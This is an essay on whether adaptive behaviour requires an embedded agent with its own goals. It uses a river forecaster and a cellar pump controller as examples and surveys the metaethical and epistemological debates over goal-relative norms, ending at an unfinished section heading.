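# Why agency may require an embedded, goal-relative system rather than a passive system fed data

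## The argument and the terms it uses

In philosophy and cognitive science, an agent is a system that does something by itself, in an environment, according to a goal or norm. A norm here is any standard by which something can succeed or fail, or be correct or incorrect. This definition is close to one that Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, take from a survey of usage in robotics, philosophy and psychology. Writers disagree about what "by itself" requires and where the goal has to come from. Philosophers have tended to take deliberate human action as their model, which makes simpler kinds of agency hard to account for, as Pacherie points out in *Agency* (2026). Engineers have used the word more broadly. The standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, applies it to systems that receive percepts from an environment and perform actions. Wong, in *Interrogating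 artificial agency*, criticizes them for never defending the premise that artificial systems are agents.

One line of argument in this dispute starts from goals. Its defenders hold that nothing can go right or wrong except relative to a goal. They infer that an artificial system which behaves adaptively must be an agent acting in the world, and that a system which merely receives data falls short, however much data it gets. In five steps:

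1. Nothing counts as a success, an error or a reason (a consideration in favour of an action or a belief) except relative to a goal.
2. A goal must belong to a system for which things can go well or badly.
3. Adaptive behaviour is behaviour that a system adjusts by that standard.
4. A system that only receives data has no such goal and cannot test what it receives.
5. So an adaptive artificial system must be an agent in the world.

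Richard Sutton put forward most of the argument in a 2025 interview published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as *Richard Sutton*. Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that earn more reward. He said that without a goal there is no right thing to do or say, and that a program that only predicts text has no real goal. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue for the first two steps from biology. They say that an organism has to keep itself alive, which gives it a standard of its own, whereas people impose a machine's purposes on it. Lewis reports in *Agency, goals, and perspective* that one of their co-authors, the philosopher Denis Walsh, holds that norms are objective facts about how an organism with goals relates to its surroundings, just as it is an objective fact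 that chocolate is bad for dogs.

These supporters of the conclusion disagree about how much it takes for a goal to belong to a system. Sutton thinks reinforcement learning already produces systems of the right kind, and that AI research should build on them. Jaeger and colleagues think only organisms are true agents, so no program could satisfy step 5.

### A river and a cellar

Suppose a town on a river uses two machines. One is a forecasting program that engineers fitted to twenty years of records. Every hour it receives readings from gauges upstream and prints a prediction of the water level at the town bridge six hours later. The other is a pump controller in a cellar near the bank. It reads a water sensor in the floor and switches a pump on or off to keep the cellar dry.

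One night the forecast is 40 centimetres too low. By step 1, this is an error only because the town wants to know the water level. If the streets flood, the program is no worse off. It has an assigned goal, which is one that a designer, user or observer gives to a system. On a strict reading, step 2 requires an own goal, which is one that a system has because of what it is or does, regardless of who is watching or using it.

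The pump controller also fails that test. A wet cellar is bad for the householder. Water might also ruin the controller's circuit board, but the controller isn't designed to prevent that, and it would run the pump the same way if the board were safe in the attic. So a machine can have a task without having a goal of its own. A strict defender of step 2 must therefore exclude both the controller and the forecaster. A defender who counts assigned goals can include the controller, but must then explain why the forecaster's assigned goal of accuracy doesn't count too. One commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* takes the second view against Sutton, arguing that the goals need not be the system's own because an intelligent servant is conceivable.

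Sutton told Patel that prediction is not a goal, because it changes nothing: "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them." (A token is a word or a piece of one.) Likewise, a forecaster doesn't influence the river levels they predict. This argument makes influence on the world part of what it means to have a goal. That is a substantial assumption, and someone who simply wants to know tomorrow's weather might disagree with it.

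The second half of step 4, that a system which only receives data cannot test it, needs care. Six hours after each forecast, the reading from the bridge comes in, and anyone can compare the two numbers. Sutton counts predicting and then seeing what happens as contact with the truth. By his standard, the forecaster's predictions are tested every hour, and a forecaster that kept adjusting itself after each miss would be learning from what happens.

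The forecaster cannot intervene, which means setting a variable to see what follows rather than only observing its value. If the keeper of an upstream sluice nearly always opens it when it rains, the records mix the effects of the rain and the sluice. Opening the sluice on a dry day would separate them, but the forecaster has no way to do that. The pump controller can intervene a little. If it empties the sump in dry weather and the water comes back within minutes, the likely cause is a leaking pipe and not the river. *Generating meaning* (Pezzulo and colleagues, 2024) bases its argument on this kind of test. It contrasts the passive models that generative AI systems learn with embodied agents, which keep testing their best models by intervening on their worlds. The paper's version of step 4 excludes the river forecaster, which Sutton's remark about prediction does not do on its own.

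### Four senses of "embedded"

Defenders of the argument often say that an adaptive system must be embedded in its world. "Embedded" can mean at least four things, and the two machines help to distinguish them.

In the weakest sense, a system is embedded if it is in an action loop, meaning that its outputs change what it receives next. The pump controller is in an action loop because it runs the pump, which lowers the water and therefore the next sensor reading. The forecaster is not in one as long as nobody acts on its forecasts. If a dam keeper reads them and releases water early, the forecasts affect the levels that the gauges report, and the program is then in a loop even though its code hasn't changed. In this report, "embedded" without further qualification means in an action loop with the world that the system deals with.

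Having a body is different from being in a feedback loop. A controller bolted to the cellar wall, with its float and pump, has a simple body. A program on a distant server could switch the same pump over the internet, and it would be in the same loop with virtually no body. The gauge station on the riverbank has a body, with a casing, a sensor and a fixed place outdoors, but it only records, so it is not in a loop.

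A still stronger sense is self-maintenance, activity by which a system keeps up the conditions of its own existence. The usual example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The sugar feeds its metabolism, which makes its parts and the membrane around them, so swimming helps the bacterium stay in existence. Barandiaran and Almendros use the bacterium to illustrate three conditions for agency, which they call individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry. The pump controller maintains the cellar but relies on an electrician for its own maintenance. For authors who require self-maintenance, better hardware would not make such a system an agent. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that no purely algorithmic system can have true agency, even inside a robot.

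The last sense of "embedded" comes from the formal study of idealised agents, where an embedded agent is a physical part of the world it models. AIXI, an uncomputable ideal agent, is not embedded in this sense. In *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency*, mattmacdermott (2023) explains that AIXI sits outside its environment and can hold every possible model of it in full detail. Real machines are inside their worlds and smaller than them. For example, the town's forecasting program may run on a computer in a basement by the river, where the flood it predicts will cut off its power, though the program has no variable for that. The program is embedded in this sense but still has no influence on the river.

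An argument for one of these requirements is not an argument for the others. Pezzulo and colleagues' point about intervention supports at most the need for an action loop, which a pump controller on a remote server would meet. The biological argument for step 2 requires self-maintenance, which no pump controller comes close to. Establishing the need for a loop therefore does not establish that machines need bodies or metabolisms.

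### Passive in training, passive in use

A passive system receives data that it did not select, and its outputs do not change what it receives. A machine that learns can be passive during training, when a procedure adjusts the numbers that determine its behaviour (its parameters), during use, or during both. The river forecaster is passive in both. If an engineer let the trained forecaster's predictions control the pump, starting it before the water arrives, the machine would be passive in training and embedded in use. A controller that learned by switching a real pump for a winter, and now only logs what it would have done, would be embedded in training and passive in use.

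The distinction matters most for language models, the programs behind chatbots, because their makers build them in stages. As Barandiaran and Almendros describe it, the model starts with random parameters. It takes in some text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then compares these probabilities with the token that did come next and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Given "Elephants don't play", an untrained model may rank "purple" as the most likely next word, while a trained one ranks "chess" first. GPT-3, a model from 2020, was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The model is passive throughout this stage because its predictions don't alter the text.

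The next stage is reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs. The model writes answers, people or a second model rate them, and training makes highly rated kinds of answers more likely. The model's answers now determine the feedback it gets. This is an action loop, though the model's environment consists of raters. Finally, developers connect the model to tools such as web browsers, search engines and programming consoles. A query brings back a page the model would not otherwise have received, and a command can change a file the model will read later.

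A language model of 2026 is therefore not purely passive. The longest-established stage of its training is passive, but its later training and much of its use are not. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from these later stages, through techniques applied after the initial training and extra computation at the time of use. Models remain passive in one respect. As Barandiaran and Almendros stress, what a model processes in use does not change its parameters. Only the text carries over, because the model adds each new token to its input and reads the whole again. Developers can add outside memory, which is in effect a longer text to consult.

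Part of the disagreement in Sutton's interview comes from confusing training with use. Sutton said that a language model is never surprised, because nothing in it changes when something unexpected happens. Patel replied that such a model does predict the next token and update on the surprise. Patel is right about training, but the parameters stay fixed during use, so Sutton is largely right there. Sutton also argued that the next token is what the model should say, not how the world will respond, and this objection does apply to the first stage of training.

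Patel then raised reinforcement learning. He suggested that a model that reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad surely has the goal of getting problems right. Sutton replied that the physical world is different, because there one has to learn the consequences of actions. But he conceded that in mathematics a system can have the goal of finding a proof, a goal that it is "in some way given". This concession means that an assigned goal can count, and that step 4 does not cover every system that began as a text predictor. How far such training carries over to the physical world remains in dispute.

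### What agency is, and what adaptive behaviour needs

The argument can support two claims, one about what agency is and one about what adaptive behaviour needs. The first is that a system without its own goal, or without a body or a metabolism, is not an agent, whatever it manages to do. The second is that such a system will fail at certain tasks. Barandiaran and Almendros distinguish these claims. They consider it an open empirical question whether systems built on language models can operate "as if" they were agents, but their case that such systems are not autonomous agents is based on how the systems work and does not depend on the answer.

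The claims are most easily confused at step 3, because "adaptive" can mean two things. If it means adjusted by the system's own standard of going well or badly, then a system with no such standard cannot behave adaptively by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. If it means coping well when circumstances change, as most engineers would understand it, then whether a system needs its own goal to cope is an empirical question that the first three steps do not settle.

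Suppose the machine that was passive in training and now runs the pump faces a flood larger than any in its twenty years of records. If the cellar stays dry, that is evidence against the claim about adaptive behaviour, at least for cellars, but Jaeger could accept the result and still deny that the machine is an agent. If the cellar floods, the claim gains some support, though perhaps the engineers just built a poor forecaster, and the result still wouldn't settle whether the machine is an agent.

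We can draw conclusions about what agency is from performance only if we have a theory that connects the two. Wong distinguishes architectural approaches, based on whether a system has a certain internal organisation, from behavioural ones, based on whether an observer does best to treat the system as acting. On the behavioural approach, a dry cellar is some evidence of agency. Wong wants both kinds of evidence because he thinks the behavioural approach on its own leads us to attribute agency too freely. People readily see agency in geometric shapes moving on a screen, and he expects that we would stop attributing agency to a system if we found nothing inside it that could support agency.

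In his paper, Jaeger grants that algorithms may outdo people at particular tasks, but he makes setting one's own goals part of the definition of general intelligence, so on his view no test score could show that an algorithm has general intelligence. He also holds that algorithms cannot deal with ambiguous and ill-defined situations. This second claim can be tested, for example by seeing how an algorithm handles a kind of flood that has never been recorded.

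## Whether reasons for action depend on goals

Walsh, a philosopher of biology, defends step 1 by appealing to living things. In Lewis's retelling of the chocolate example, "chocolate is bad for dogs" became true when dogs came into existence with the physiology they have. The badness depends on how the chemistry of chocolate interacts with a dog's physiology, not on the chocolate alone, since the same bar is a treat for the dog's owner.

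Walsh's water example is similar. Tiny insects can walk on water, people sink and have to swim, and a blue whale is so large that water is a thin medium for it. Jaeger and colleagues, including Walsh, compare a porpoise with a paramecium, a single-celled creature that has to drill its way through water as if through syrup. The water's stickiness hardly affects the porpoise, which needs a streamlined body instead. So whether water is easy to move through depends on the animal.

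His third example is maps. A cycling map that leaves out a steep hill is wrong, and the cyclist who bought it can ask for a refund. A subway map is no worse for leaving out every hill. What a map should show depends on its purpose, but given that purpose, the mapmaker can get it right or wrong.

Walsh, in *The normative perspective*, uses this idea against an old argument in ethics, which holds that norms cannot be natural facts because a complete list of the natural facts would need no words like "good" or "ought". Walsh replies that scientists always describe the world from some perspective, and that some things can be seen from one perspective but not another. Mechanics and biochemistry do not reveal norms because norms arise from an agent's dealings with its setting. Walsh (2024), in *Norms are Like Colours*, adds that colours also exist only for creatures that can take a perspective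 on their circumstances, and that they pose no problem for a scientific view of the world.

Lewis says that norms on this view are both objective and dependent on a perspective, while Walsh, in the abstract for a talk at the KLI, a research institute in Austria, calls such facts "neither subjective nor objective". They disagree mostly about how to use the word "objective". Evers, in *Subjectivist Theories of Normative Language*, counts a normative fact as objective only if it does not depend on people's variable ends, rules or attitudes. A fact could fail that test because it depends on someone's aims, yet still not depend on anyone's opinion. Step 1 needs norms to be factual only in this weaker sense.

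The examples don't all support step 1 equally well. Water holds up an insect whether or not the insect is trying to get anywhere, so that case shows only that some facts are relative to a body, not that they are relative to a goal. Even "bad for" can apply where there are no goals, since salt water is bad for steel. Walsh can get from "chocolate can stop a dog's heart" to "something has gone wrong" only if the dog has goals that a stopped heart would frustrate.

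He argues for this separately in *Mechanism and purpose* (2012), where he models explanation by goals on explanation by mechanisms. He says both need a relation that holds steady across a range of conditions and a description that makes the relation intelligible. His 2015 book *Organisms, Agency, and Evolution* goes further and makes purposive organisms the basic subject matter of biology. In *Forces, friction and fractionation* (2017), Buskell and Currie call that a radical change in our metaphysical picture of life and critically examine his arguments for it. Most readers will grant that a dog has goals, but paramecia are a harder case. Biologists' accounts of where such goals could come from are a separate subject.

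### What people want and what they have reason to do

Moral philosophers reached a claim similar to step 1 by thinking about human action. Immanuel Kant distinguished hypothetical imperatives, which apply only if you have a certain goal, from categorical ones, which apply whatever you want. He thought moral requirements were categorical. Philippa Foot disputed this in her 1972 article *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives*.

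Foot pointed out that etiquette also has rules that apply whatever you want. The rule that one answers a third-person invitation in the third person applies even to a guest who thinks it is silly, but few people would say that this gives the guest a reason to follow it. So saying "you should" to people who don't care does not show that they have a reason to comply. Foot concluded that someone who rejects morality because they see no reason to obey it may be a villain but need not be inconsistent. She did not think this weakened morality. The citizens who held Leningrad through the siege acted from devotion to the city, and it did not trouble them that they might not have had that devotion.

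Foot later gave up this view. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she based standards of good and bad on the kind of living thing being judged, which brings her closer to Walsh. The book belongs to a tradition that goes back to Aristotle through Peter Geach, who argued that "good" has no definite meaning until we say what kind of thing is being called good. In Eckert's (2025) example, a knife made of butter is a bad knife because it can't do what knives are for.

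Bernard Williams gave the best-known account of reasons that depend on the agent in *Internal and External Reasons*, collected in his 1981 book *Moral Luck*. He held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from motivations they already have. These motivations are broader than what "goal" usually means, since they include desires, loyalties, projects, habits of feeling and dispositions to judge things good or bad.

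Deliberation has to be sound, so people can be wrong about their reasons. Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it actually contains petrol. The man thinks he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, but he is mistaken. This is a norm in the required sense because he can get it wrong, and it depends on what he wants.

Williams then discusses Owen Wingrave, the hero of a Henry James story, whose family insists that he must become a soldier like his forefathers. Owen has no wish to enlist and hates everything about military life, but his family might say that he has a reason to enlist anyway. Williams argues that a reason must be able to explain why somebody acts, and that this one could move Owen only if something he already cared about led him to accept it. It would then be the kind of reason Williams accepts. If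 nothing Owen cares about could lead him to accept it, Williams thinks the family is bullying him while claiming to tell him a fact.

Someone could agree with Williams that reasons depend on desires and still believe that everybody has the same moral reasons. Evers cites Michael Smith, who holds that fully informed and fully rational people would all come to have the same desires about moral matters. Williams, by contrast, allows that two people could reason perfectly and still have reasons to do different things. Evers sees no good argument that people would converge as Smith claims, and it is a lot to assume about people as different as Owen and his relatives.

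### A formula for "ought"

Stephen Finlay proposes a more general version of step 1, as an account of what the words mean. Finlay (2009), in *Oughts and Ends*, claims that every normative "ought" has an end attached, whether or not the speaker mentions it. The full form is "in order that *e*, it ought to be the case that *p*", where *e* is the end. He then defines this without using any normative words:

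*p* is more likely than any relevant alternative, given the circumstances and given that *e* comes about.

Suppose a householder has three options, and the sentence at issue is "To keep the cellar dry tonight, the householder ought to start the pump." The cellar would stay dry with a probability of 0.9 if she started the pump, 0.6 if she stacked sandbags and 0.3 if she went to bed. If the options are equally likely to begin with and we learn only that the cellar was dry in the morning, the probability that she started the pump is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3), or one half. The probability is one third for the sandbags and one sixth for going to bed. Starting the pump is the most probable option given a dry cellar, so the sentence is true.

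The formula has to treat the options as equally likely. Suppose this householder goes to bed early nine nights in ten, and does each of the other things one night in twenty. A dry cellar in the morning would then most probably mean that she had gone to bed early (about 78 per cent), and by the formula she ought to do so. But what someone ought to do shouldn't depend on how likely they are to do it anyway. Finlay noticed this problem, so he excludes from the circumstances any facts about what the person is likely to choose. The formula then picks out the option most likely to bring about the end.

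Finlay also defines goodness and reasons in terms of ends. According to Gregory's (2015) review of Finlay's book *Confusion of Tongues*, Finlay holds that something is good if it makes some end more likely, and that a reason for doing something is whatever explains why it would be good to do it. The rising river is a reason to start the pump because it explains why starting the pump makes a dry cellar more likely.

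The theory is attractive partly because it connects two uses of "ought" that philosophers have usually treated as unrelated. When the forecaster's engineer says that the flood ought to reach the bridge by six, she is only saying what is likely. On Finlay's account, "ought" has the same meaning when someone tells the householder, "You ought to start the pump," except that this speaker has added a goal.

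The formula also gives some odd results. For example, the surest way to keep a cellar dry may be to fill it with concrete. Finlay discusses a fugitive whose surest way to evade arrest is to shoot himself. Finlay answers that we usually mean a fuller end, such as evading arrest unharmed, or that we leave such options out of the comparison. Both answers are reasonable, but they bring in the person's other ends, and the formula has no obvious way to balance one end against another. Evers finds new problems for the theory in judgments that take several ends into account. He still thinks it is the best theory of normative language for someone who already denies that there are objective normative facts. This helps a defender of step 1, though it assumes much of what Parfit and Korsgaard dispute.

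*Confusion of Tongues* (Finlay 2014) presents the definitions as entirely non-normative. Janice Dowell and Alex Worsnip, commenting on the book, doubted that they were, and *Reply to Worsnip, Dowell, and Koehn* (Finlay 2020) responds to their doubts. Even if the definitions succeed, they concern only the meaning of "ought". A philosopher could accept that every "ought" refers to an end and still hold that some ends are worth having regardless of what anyone wants.

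### Indifference to agony

Derek Parfit thought that some reasons do not depend on our desires or aims. In *On What Matters* (2011), he imagines someone who knows that a future event will put him in agony. After thinking it over as well as anyone could, he has no desire to avoid the agony, and it won't interfere with anything else he wants. If all reasons depended on desires and aims, this person would have no reason to avoid the agony, even if he could do so with no effort. Parfit found this conclusion unbelievable. He argued that we all have a reason to want to avoid agony because of what agony is like.

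Parfit had described a stranger case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will come on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays or about himself, but Parfit thought his preference was still irrational.

Sharon Street replied in a 2009 article, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. She accepts the conclusion that Parfit finds incredible, that if the man's attitudes really do fit together, he has no reason to trade the agony for the ache. She thinks readers resist this because they don't imagine him thoroughly. They picture an ordinary person who has overlooked something and will regret it, and an ordinary person would have a reason to choose differently. Without those assumptions, the man is very alien, but it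 is much harder to say what he has got wrong. She argues that we find him so alien because natural selection strongly favours creatures that care about avoiding injury on every day of the week.

Street's reply shows that the view is consistent, but the view is still uncomfortable because most people feel that agony counts directly against an option. The evolutionary story would explain that feeling whether or not the feeling is correct. Parfit's case is probably the best reason to doubt that step 1 holds without exception.

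Parfit's view would not support treating a passive system as an agent, however. If agony gives someone a reason to avoid it whatever they want, it does so because of how it feels, and a river-forecasting system feels nothing. The man facing agony can fare badly, as step 2 requires, even if he has no goal of avoiding it. A defender of the argument could therefore give up part of step 1 and still require that an agent be able to fare badly.

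### Moral demands and the rule about means

Moral claims seem to bind people regardless of their goals, but step 1 rules this out. When a man says he doesn't mind if his government tortures people, we don't normally withdraw the claim that he ought not to condone it. By contrast, if I tell a fugitive to mingle with the crowd and then learn that he wants to be caught, I withdraw the advice.

Finlay's reply distinguishes what a sentence means from what a speaker conveys by using it. A parent who says "In this family, we do not belch at the table" usually says it just after somebody has belched. The parent talks as if everyone already shared the rule, and so demands that they share it. Finlay thinks a moral "ought" works the same way. The speaker leaves out the end, for example that innocent people not suffer, as though everyone present cared about it. If the hearer plainly doesn't, the remark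 comes across as a demand that he care. The sentence itself still states only what would serve that end.

This covers much moral talk, and also the feeling that there is little point in arguing further with someone who sees nothing wrong with hurting people. Finlay reads "good for its own sake" as "good for bringing itself about", and Gregory points out a strange consequence, that everything is then good for its own sake. Finlay accepts this and says that people assert such trivial truths only to press others to change their goals.

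Gregory's main objection is that people have moral thoughts as well as moral conversations. Someone who privately decides that she ought to tell the truth isn't putting pressure on an audience, yet the thought may determine what she does. Finlay answers that some features of conversation have counterparts in thought, since people can think sarcastically. Gregory doubts that this is enough, and he seems right. Finlay's theory is most convincing when one person is telling another what to do. Foot's comparison with etiquette helps somewhat with private thought, because it explains how a person can recognise that a rule applies to her and still ask whether she has any reason to follow it. But it doesn't explain why many people consider that question settled once they recognise a moral rule.

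Christine Korsgaard's objection concerns the rule "take the means to your ends", which everyone in this debate seems to rely on. In her 1997 article *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, she asks what gives this rule its authority. Suppose I want a dry cellar and know that I must start the pump, but feel no pull to start it. If I ought to follow the rule only because I have some further goal, such as being consistent, then I also need a reason to take the means to being consistent, which would require the rule again. So the rule can't get its authority from another goal. At least one norm therefore seems to apply to anyone who has goals without itself being relative to a goal.

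Korsgaard also argues that having an end must involve committing oneself to it. Suppose instead that my end is whatever I most want, and that what I do shows what I most want. Then if I leave the pump off, a dry cellar wasn't really my end, and I have made no mistake. But a rule that nobody can break doesn't guide anyone. She also concludes that we couldn't make sense of this commitment unless there were reasons for choosing some ends over others.

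Finlay's account avoids the regress because it contains no such rule. Starting the pump is the best way to get a dry cellar whether or not I want one, because this is a fact about probabilities. He adds that we can agree that a fugitive ought to give himself up and still sensibly ask what he ought to do in order to escape. So we can assess means without first approving of the end. But Korsgaard's objection was about failing to take the means to an end one has. If I want a dry cellar, know how to get one and have no reason not to start the pump, but still lie in bed, Finlay's facts don't explain what is wrong with me.

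Street gives a more direct answer in her 2008 article *Constructivism about Reasons*. She argues that taking the means is part of what it is to regard an end as giving you a reason. If a woman says that she has decisive reason to keep her cellar dry and must start the pump to do it, but that she has no reason whatever to start the pump, we should doubt that she means the first claim. On this view, the rule that we should take the means to our ends needs no further goal to support it, because anyone with a goal already accepts it. People can still break the rule through tiredness or distraction, as long as they don't do so all the time and with full awareness.

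If Street is right, step 1 needs a small amendment. Norms come from having goals, either from the content of a goal or from what it takes to have one at all. Korsgaard would say that this concedes her main point, since the rule holds whatever the goal is. It does concede that much. But it doesn't establish her further claim that there are reasons for choosing some goals over others, which is the claim that would do real damage to step 1. (Reasons for belief raise separate difficulties, because it is less clear what the goal would be.)

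### Relative to whose goal?

Even if step 1 is true, step 2 needs its own argument. The standard for a good chess move has to refer to winning, but the player doesn't have to want to win. A move that forces checkmate is good relative to winning whether it is made by a grandmaster, a computer, or a toddler who pushes the queen to the right square by luck. If a father is trying to lose to his daughter, the move is a mistake relative to what he wants but still good relative to winning.

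Finlay's theory makes the gap especially wide because, as Gregory notes, his ends need not be goals that anyone has. We can say, without wanting anyone dead, that a murderer who hopes to escape detection ought to use poison, and this would be true even if nobody ever wanted anyone dead. He also observes that we say how clocks and bombs ought to behave without naming an end, because their function makes the end obvious. A clock that loses ten minutes a day is a bad clock, though it has no goals. The same goes for Eckert's butter knife. Walsh's own example of a cycling map is similar, since the standard for the map comes from cyclists and not from the map.

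Williams and the early Foot do tie norms to the agent's own motivations, but only when the norms are reasons. On Williams's account, something without motivations has no reasons. So when the forecast is 40 centimetres too low, we can say that the program made an error relative to the town's goal, but not that it had a reason to print a higher number. Step 1 groups success, error and reasons together, although they have different requirements. There can be an error wherever there is a goal to measure against, but a reason, in Williams's sense, needs a goal or other motivation that belongs to whoever has the reason. Someone who defends step 2 by appealing to Williams can therefore conclude that the forecaster has no reasons, but not that it makes no errors.

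Perhaps every assigned goal or other standard depends in the end on some agent with goals of its own. Clocks, for example, have a function because people wanted to know the time, and if nobody had ever wanted anything, there would be no bad clocks. Lewis reports a similar thought from Walsh: the laws of physics existed before the first cells, but norms did not. Nobody denies that the forecaster's standard of accuracy depends on some agent, but that agent may be the town council, so the argument doesn't show that the forecaster must be an agent.

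Jaeger and colleagues argue instead that what is relevant to an organism depends on its goals and on how a situation helps or hinders them, so a system for which nothing is good or bad could never work out what is relevant for it. This is close to true by definition, but it is less obvious if the words "for it" are removed. The pump controller responds to the water level and ignores the colour of the walls, as it should if the cellar is to stay dry. Jaeger and colleagues can reply that the designer worked out in advance what was relevant. That is clearly true of a float switch, but for a system that learns which signals to attend to, we would have to look at how it learns.

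Step 3 does add something, because a system can adjust its own behaviour by a standard only if the standard plays some part in how the system works. In the pump controller, that standard is the level at which the switch turns on. The town's disappointment with last night's forecast doesn't affect how the forecaster works unless somebody feeds the error back into its parameters. But a standard can operate inside a machine and still come from someone else. If the householder decides to turn her cellar into a cistern, the controller is then doing the wrong thing every time it pumps, although nothing in it has changed.

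By contrast, chocolate is just as bad for a dog if its owner decides he would like the dog to eat it. A goal of its own would give a machine a similar standard, which would stay the same when the people around it changed their minds. Walsh's example makes a good case that animals have such standards. According to Lewis, he did not say in the talk how to approach the values that an artificial general intelligence might have.

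## Whether standards for belief and prediction depend on goals

The river forecaster only makes predictions, so theories about reasons for action do not cover it. The forecast that was 40 centimetres too low seems wrong whether or not anyone wanted to know the water level. If being wrong in this way requires no goal, step 1 fails for the passive systems the argument is supposed to exclude.

But a number can differ from the river level without being a mistake. Suppose a parking meter near the bridge prints "300" on a ticket while the water stands at 340 centimetres. The ticket isn't a bad forecast, because nobody uses it as a forecast. A defender of step 1 can accept that the mismatch is a plain fact and still hold that the number ought to match the water only if somebody has a purpose for it.

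Philosophers have mostly debated this question about human beliefs. In *Epistemic Normativity is Independent of Our Goals*, Worsnip imagines asking someone in 2022 what reason there is to believe that the pandemic will be over by the next summer. Someone who replies that the belief is comforting has misunderstood, because the questioner wants an epistemic reason, and the standard example of an epistemic reason is evidence.

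Epistemic instrumentalists hold that we have such reasons at least partly because of our goals. Someone who wants coffee needs to know when the café opens, and following the evidence is the best way to find out. On this view, that is why the sign on the café door gives her a reason to believe what it says. The view would bring belief under step 1. It also appeals to philosophers who want to explain norms without going beyond the scientific picture of the world, since it is uncontroversial that people have goals and that accurate beliefs help to achieve them.

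### Evidence about things one has no wish to know

Thomas Kelly made the best-known objection in his 2003 article *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality*. A true belief about whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed would not serve any of Kelly's goals, but if he comes across strong evidence that Russell was left-handed, he has a strong reason to believe it. Similarly, if someone tells him how a film ends before he has seen it, he has good reason to believe them, even if he was trying not to find out.

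Selim Berker's seminar handout *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011) goes through several replies. An instrumentalist might say that Kelly does want the truth about everything but sometimes wants other things more. That could explain the film, but Kelly has no competing desire in the case of Russell's hands. Or the instrumentalist might say that beliefs by their nature aim at truth, so anyone who forms a belief about Russell takes on that aim. Kelly answers that the aim of a heart is to pump blood, but it doesn't follow that everyone with a heart has the aim of having a heart that pumps blood. Similarly, a routine inside the forecaster may have the function of reducing error without giving the whole program a goal.

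Worsnip asks which goals could be the source of epistemic reasons. One candidate is a general goal of believing truths. He doubts that most people have this goal, and if they did, they would have reason to go and count the unicycles in Mexico City. Another candidate is a person's desire to know particular things. But Worsnip has no desire to know about the unicycles, and if he came across strong evidence that there are 5,327 of them, he would still have a strong reason to believe it.

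Practical goals leave the same gap and create another difficulty. Suppose I get good evidence that I may soon lose my job. Believing that I may lose it would help me look for another one in time, but it would also set off my anxiety disorder. If all reasons for belief come from practical goals, then I have one reason for the belief and one reason of the same kind against it, even though my anxiety has no bearing on whether the evidence is good.

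The theory that standards for belief depend on goals doesn't neatly fit even someone who cares only about truth. Worsnip imagines an angel who offers you perfect insight into everything else if you will believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Accepting would give you far more true beliefs, and it might make sense to try, but believing that 2 + 2 = 5 would still be irrational. In *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, Berker argues more generally that theories which start from the value of true beliefs implausibly imply that trades like this are justified.

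Engineers routinely make similar trades. A forecasting program with few adjustable parameters cannot fit every night in twenty years of records, so training will make its prediction for one quiet night slightly worse if that improves its predictions for several others. We don't consider the program irrational for this, probably because we judge it as a tool, by its overall results. So what Kelly and Worsnip find about human belief may not apply to a machine's predictions.

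### The aims of groups and the usefulness of rules

Hilary Kornblith argued in 1993 that true beliefs help people achieve their goals, whatever those goals are. Hannon and Woodard, in *The Construction of Epistemic Normativity*, respond with the example of someone who believes, on no evidence, that Central Park contains 1,765,920 blades of grass. We can criticise this belief without first finding a goal of his that it will hinder.

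Some instrumentalists reply that we always have a reason to follow the evidence because doing so as a general policy serves our goals. Hannon and Woodard compare this to following a map because it is usually reliable, even though you have good grounds to think it will mislead you today. Callahan (2023), in *Why are Epistemic Reasons Normative?*, describes a patient who is more likely to recover if she believes, against the evidence, that she will. If evidence mattered only because it was useful, it is hard to see why it would give her any reason to believe that she won't recover.

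Michelle Dyke proposed in 2021 that the relevant aims belong to groups. On this view, Kelly has a reason to believe that Russell was left-handed even if Kelly doesn't care, because Kelly belongs to a community whose aims are better served when its members believe well. The proposal also separates epistemic reasons from private advantage, since the group's aims stay the same when an individual would gain by ignoring the evidence. But critics ask why a group's aims should give each member a reason. For example, a town's aim of winning a brass band contest doesn't by itself give each resident a reason to take up the trombone.

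Hannon and Woodard keep Dyke's social approach but drop the claim about reasons. They start from the fact that people need true beliefs but cannot find out everything for themselves, so they have to rely on others, who may be lazy or believe what they want to believe. Communities reduce this risk by teaching shared rules for forming beliefs, praising people who follow them and trusting people less when they don't. If I know that you draw the same conclusions from evidence as I would, I can take your word without seeing the evidence.

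Hannon and Woodard apply this to Alexei, a husband who has strong evidence that his wife is having an affair. He knows that if he believes it he will treat her coldly and the marriage will end, so he persuades himself that she is faithful. He may have done what was best for him, but others can still criticise him, because the rule can make testimony reliable only if it also covers people who would gain by breaking it. They also borrow Bernard Williams's idea that the practice works better if people come to value accuracy for its own sake, which can explain why people don't think of the rules as merely useful.

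Hannon and Woodard accept that somebody with unusual goals might be subject to these rules and have no reason to follow them. Foot said something similar about etiquette. The drawback is that most of us would infer from "he ought to believe it" that he has a reason to believe it, an inference they are willing to reject. Their account also leaves something unexplained. Suppose a town enforced the rule that everybody must believe the mayor's flood warnings, whatever the gauges showed. Hannon and Woodard could rightly object that this rule would make testimony less reliable. But this objection relies on a fact about which rule leads to true beliefs, and no community can change that fact by praising and blaming people.

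### Many ends together

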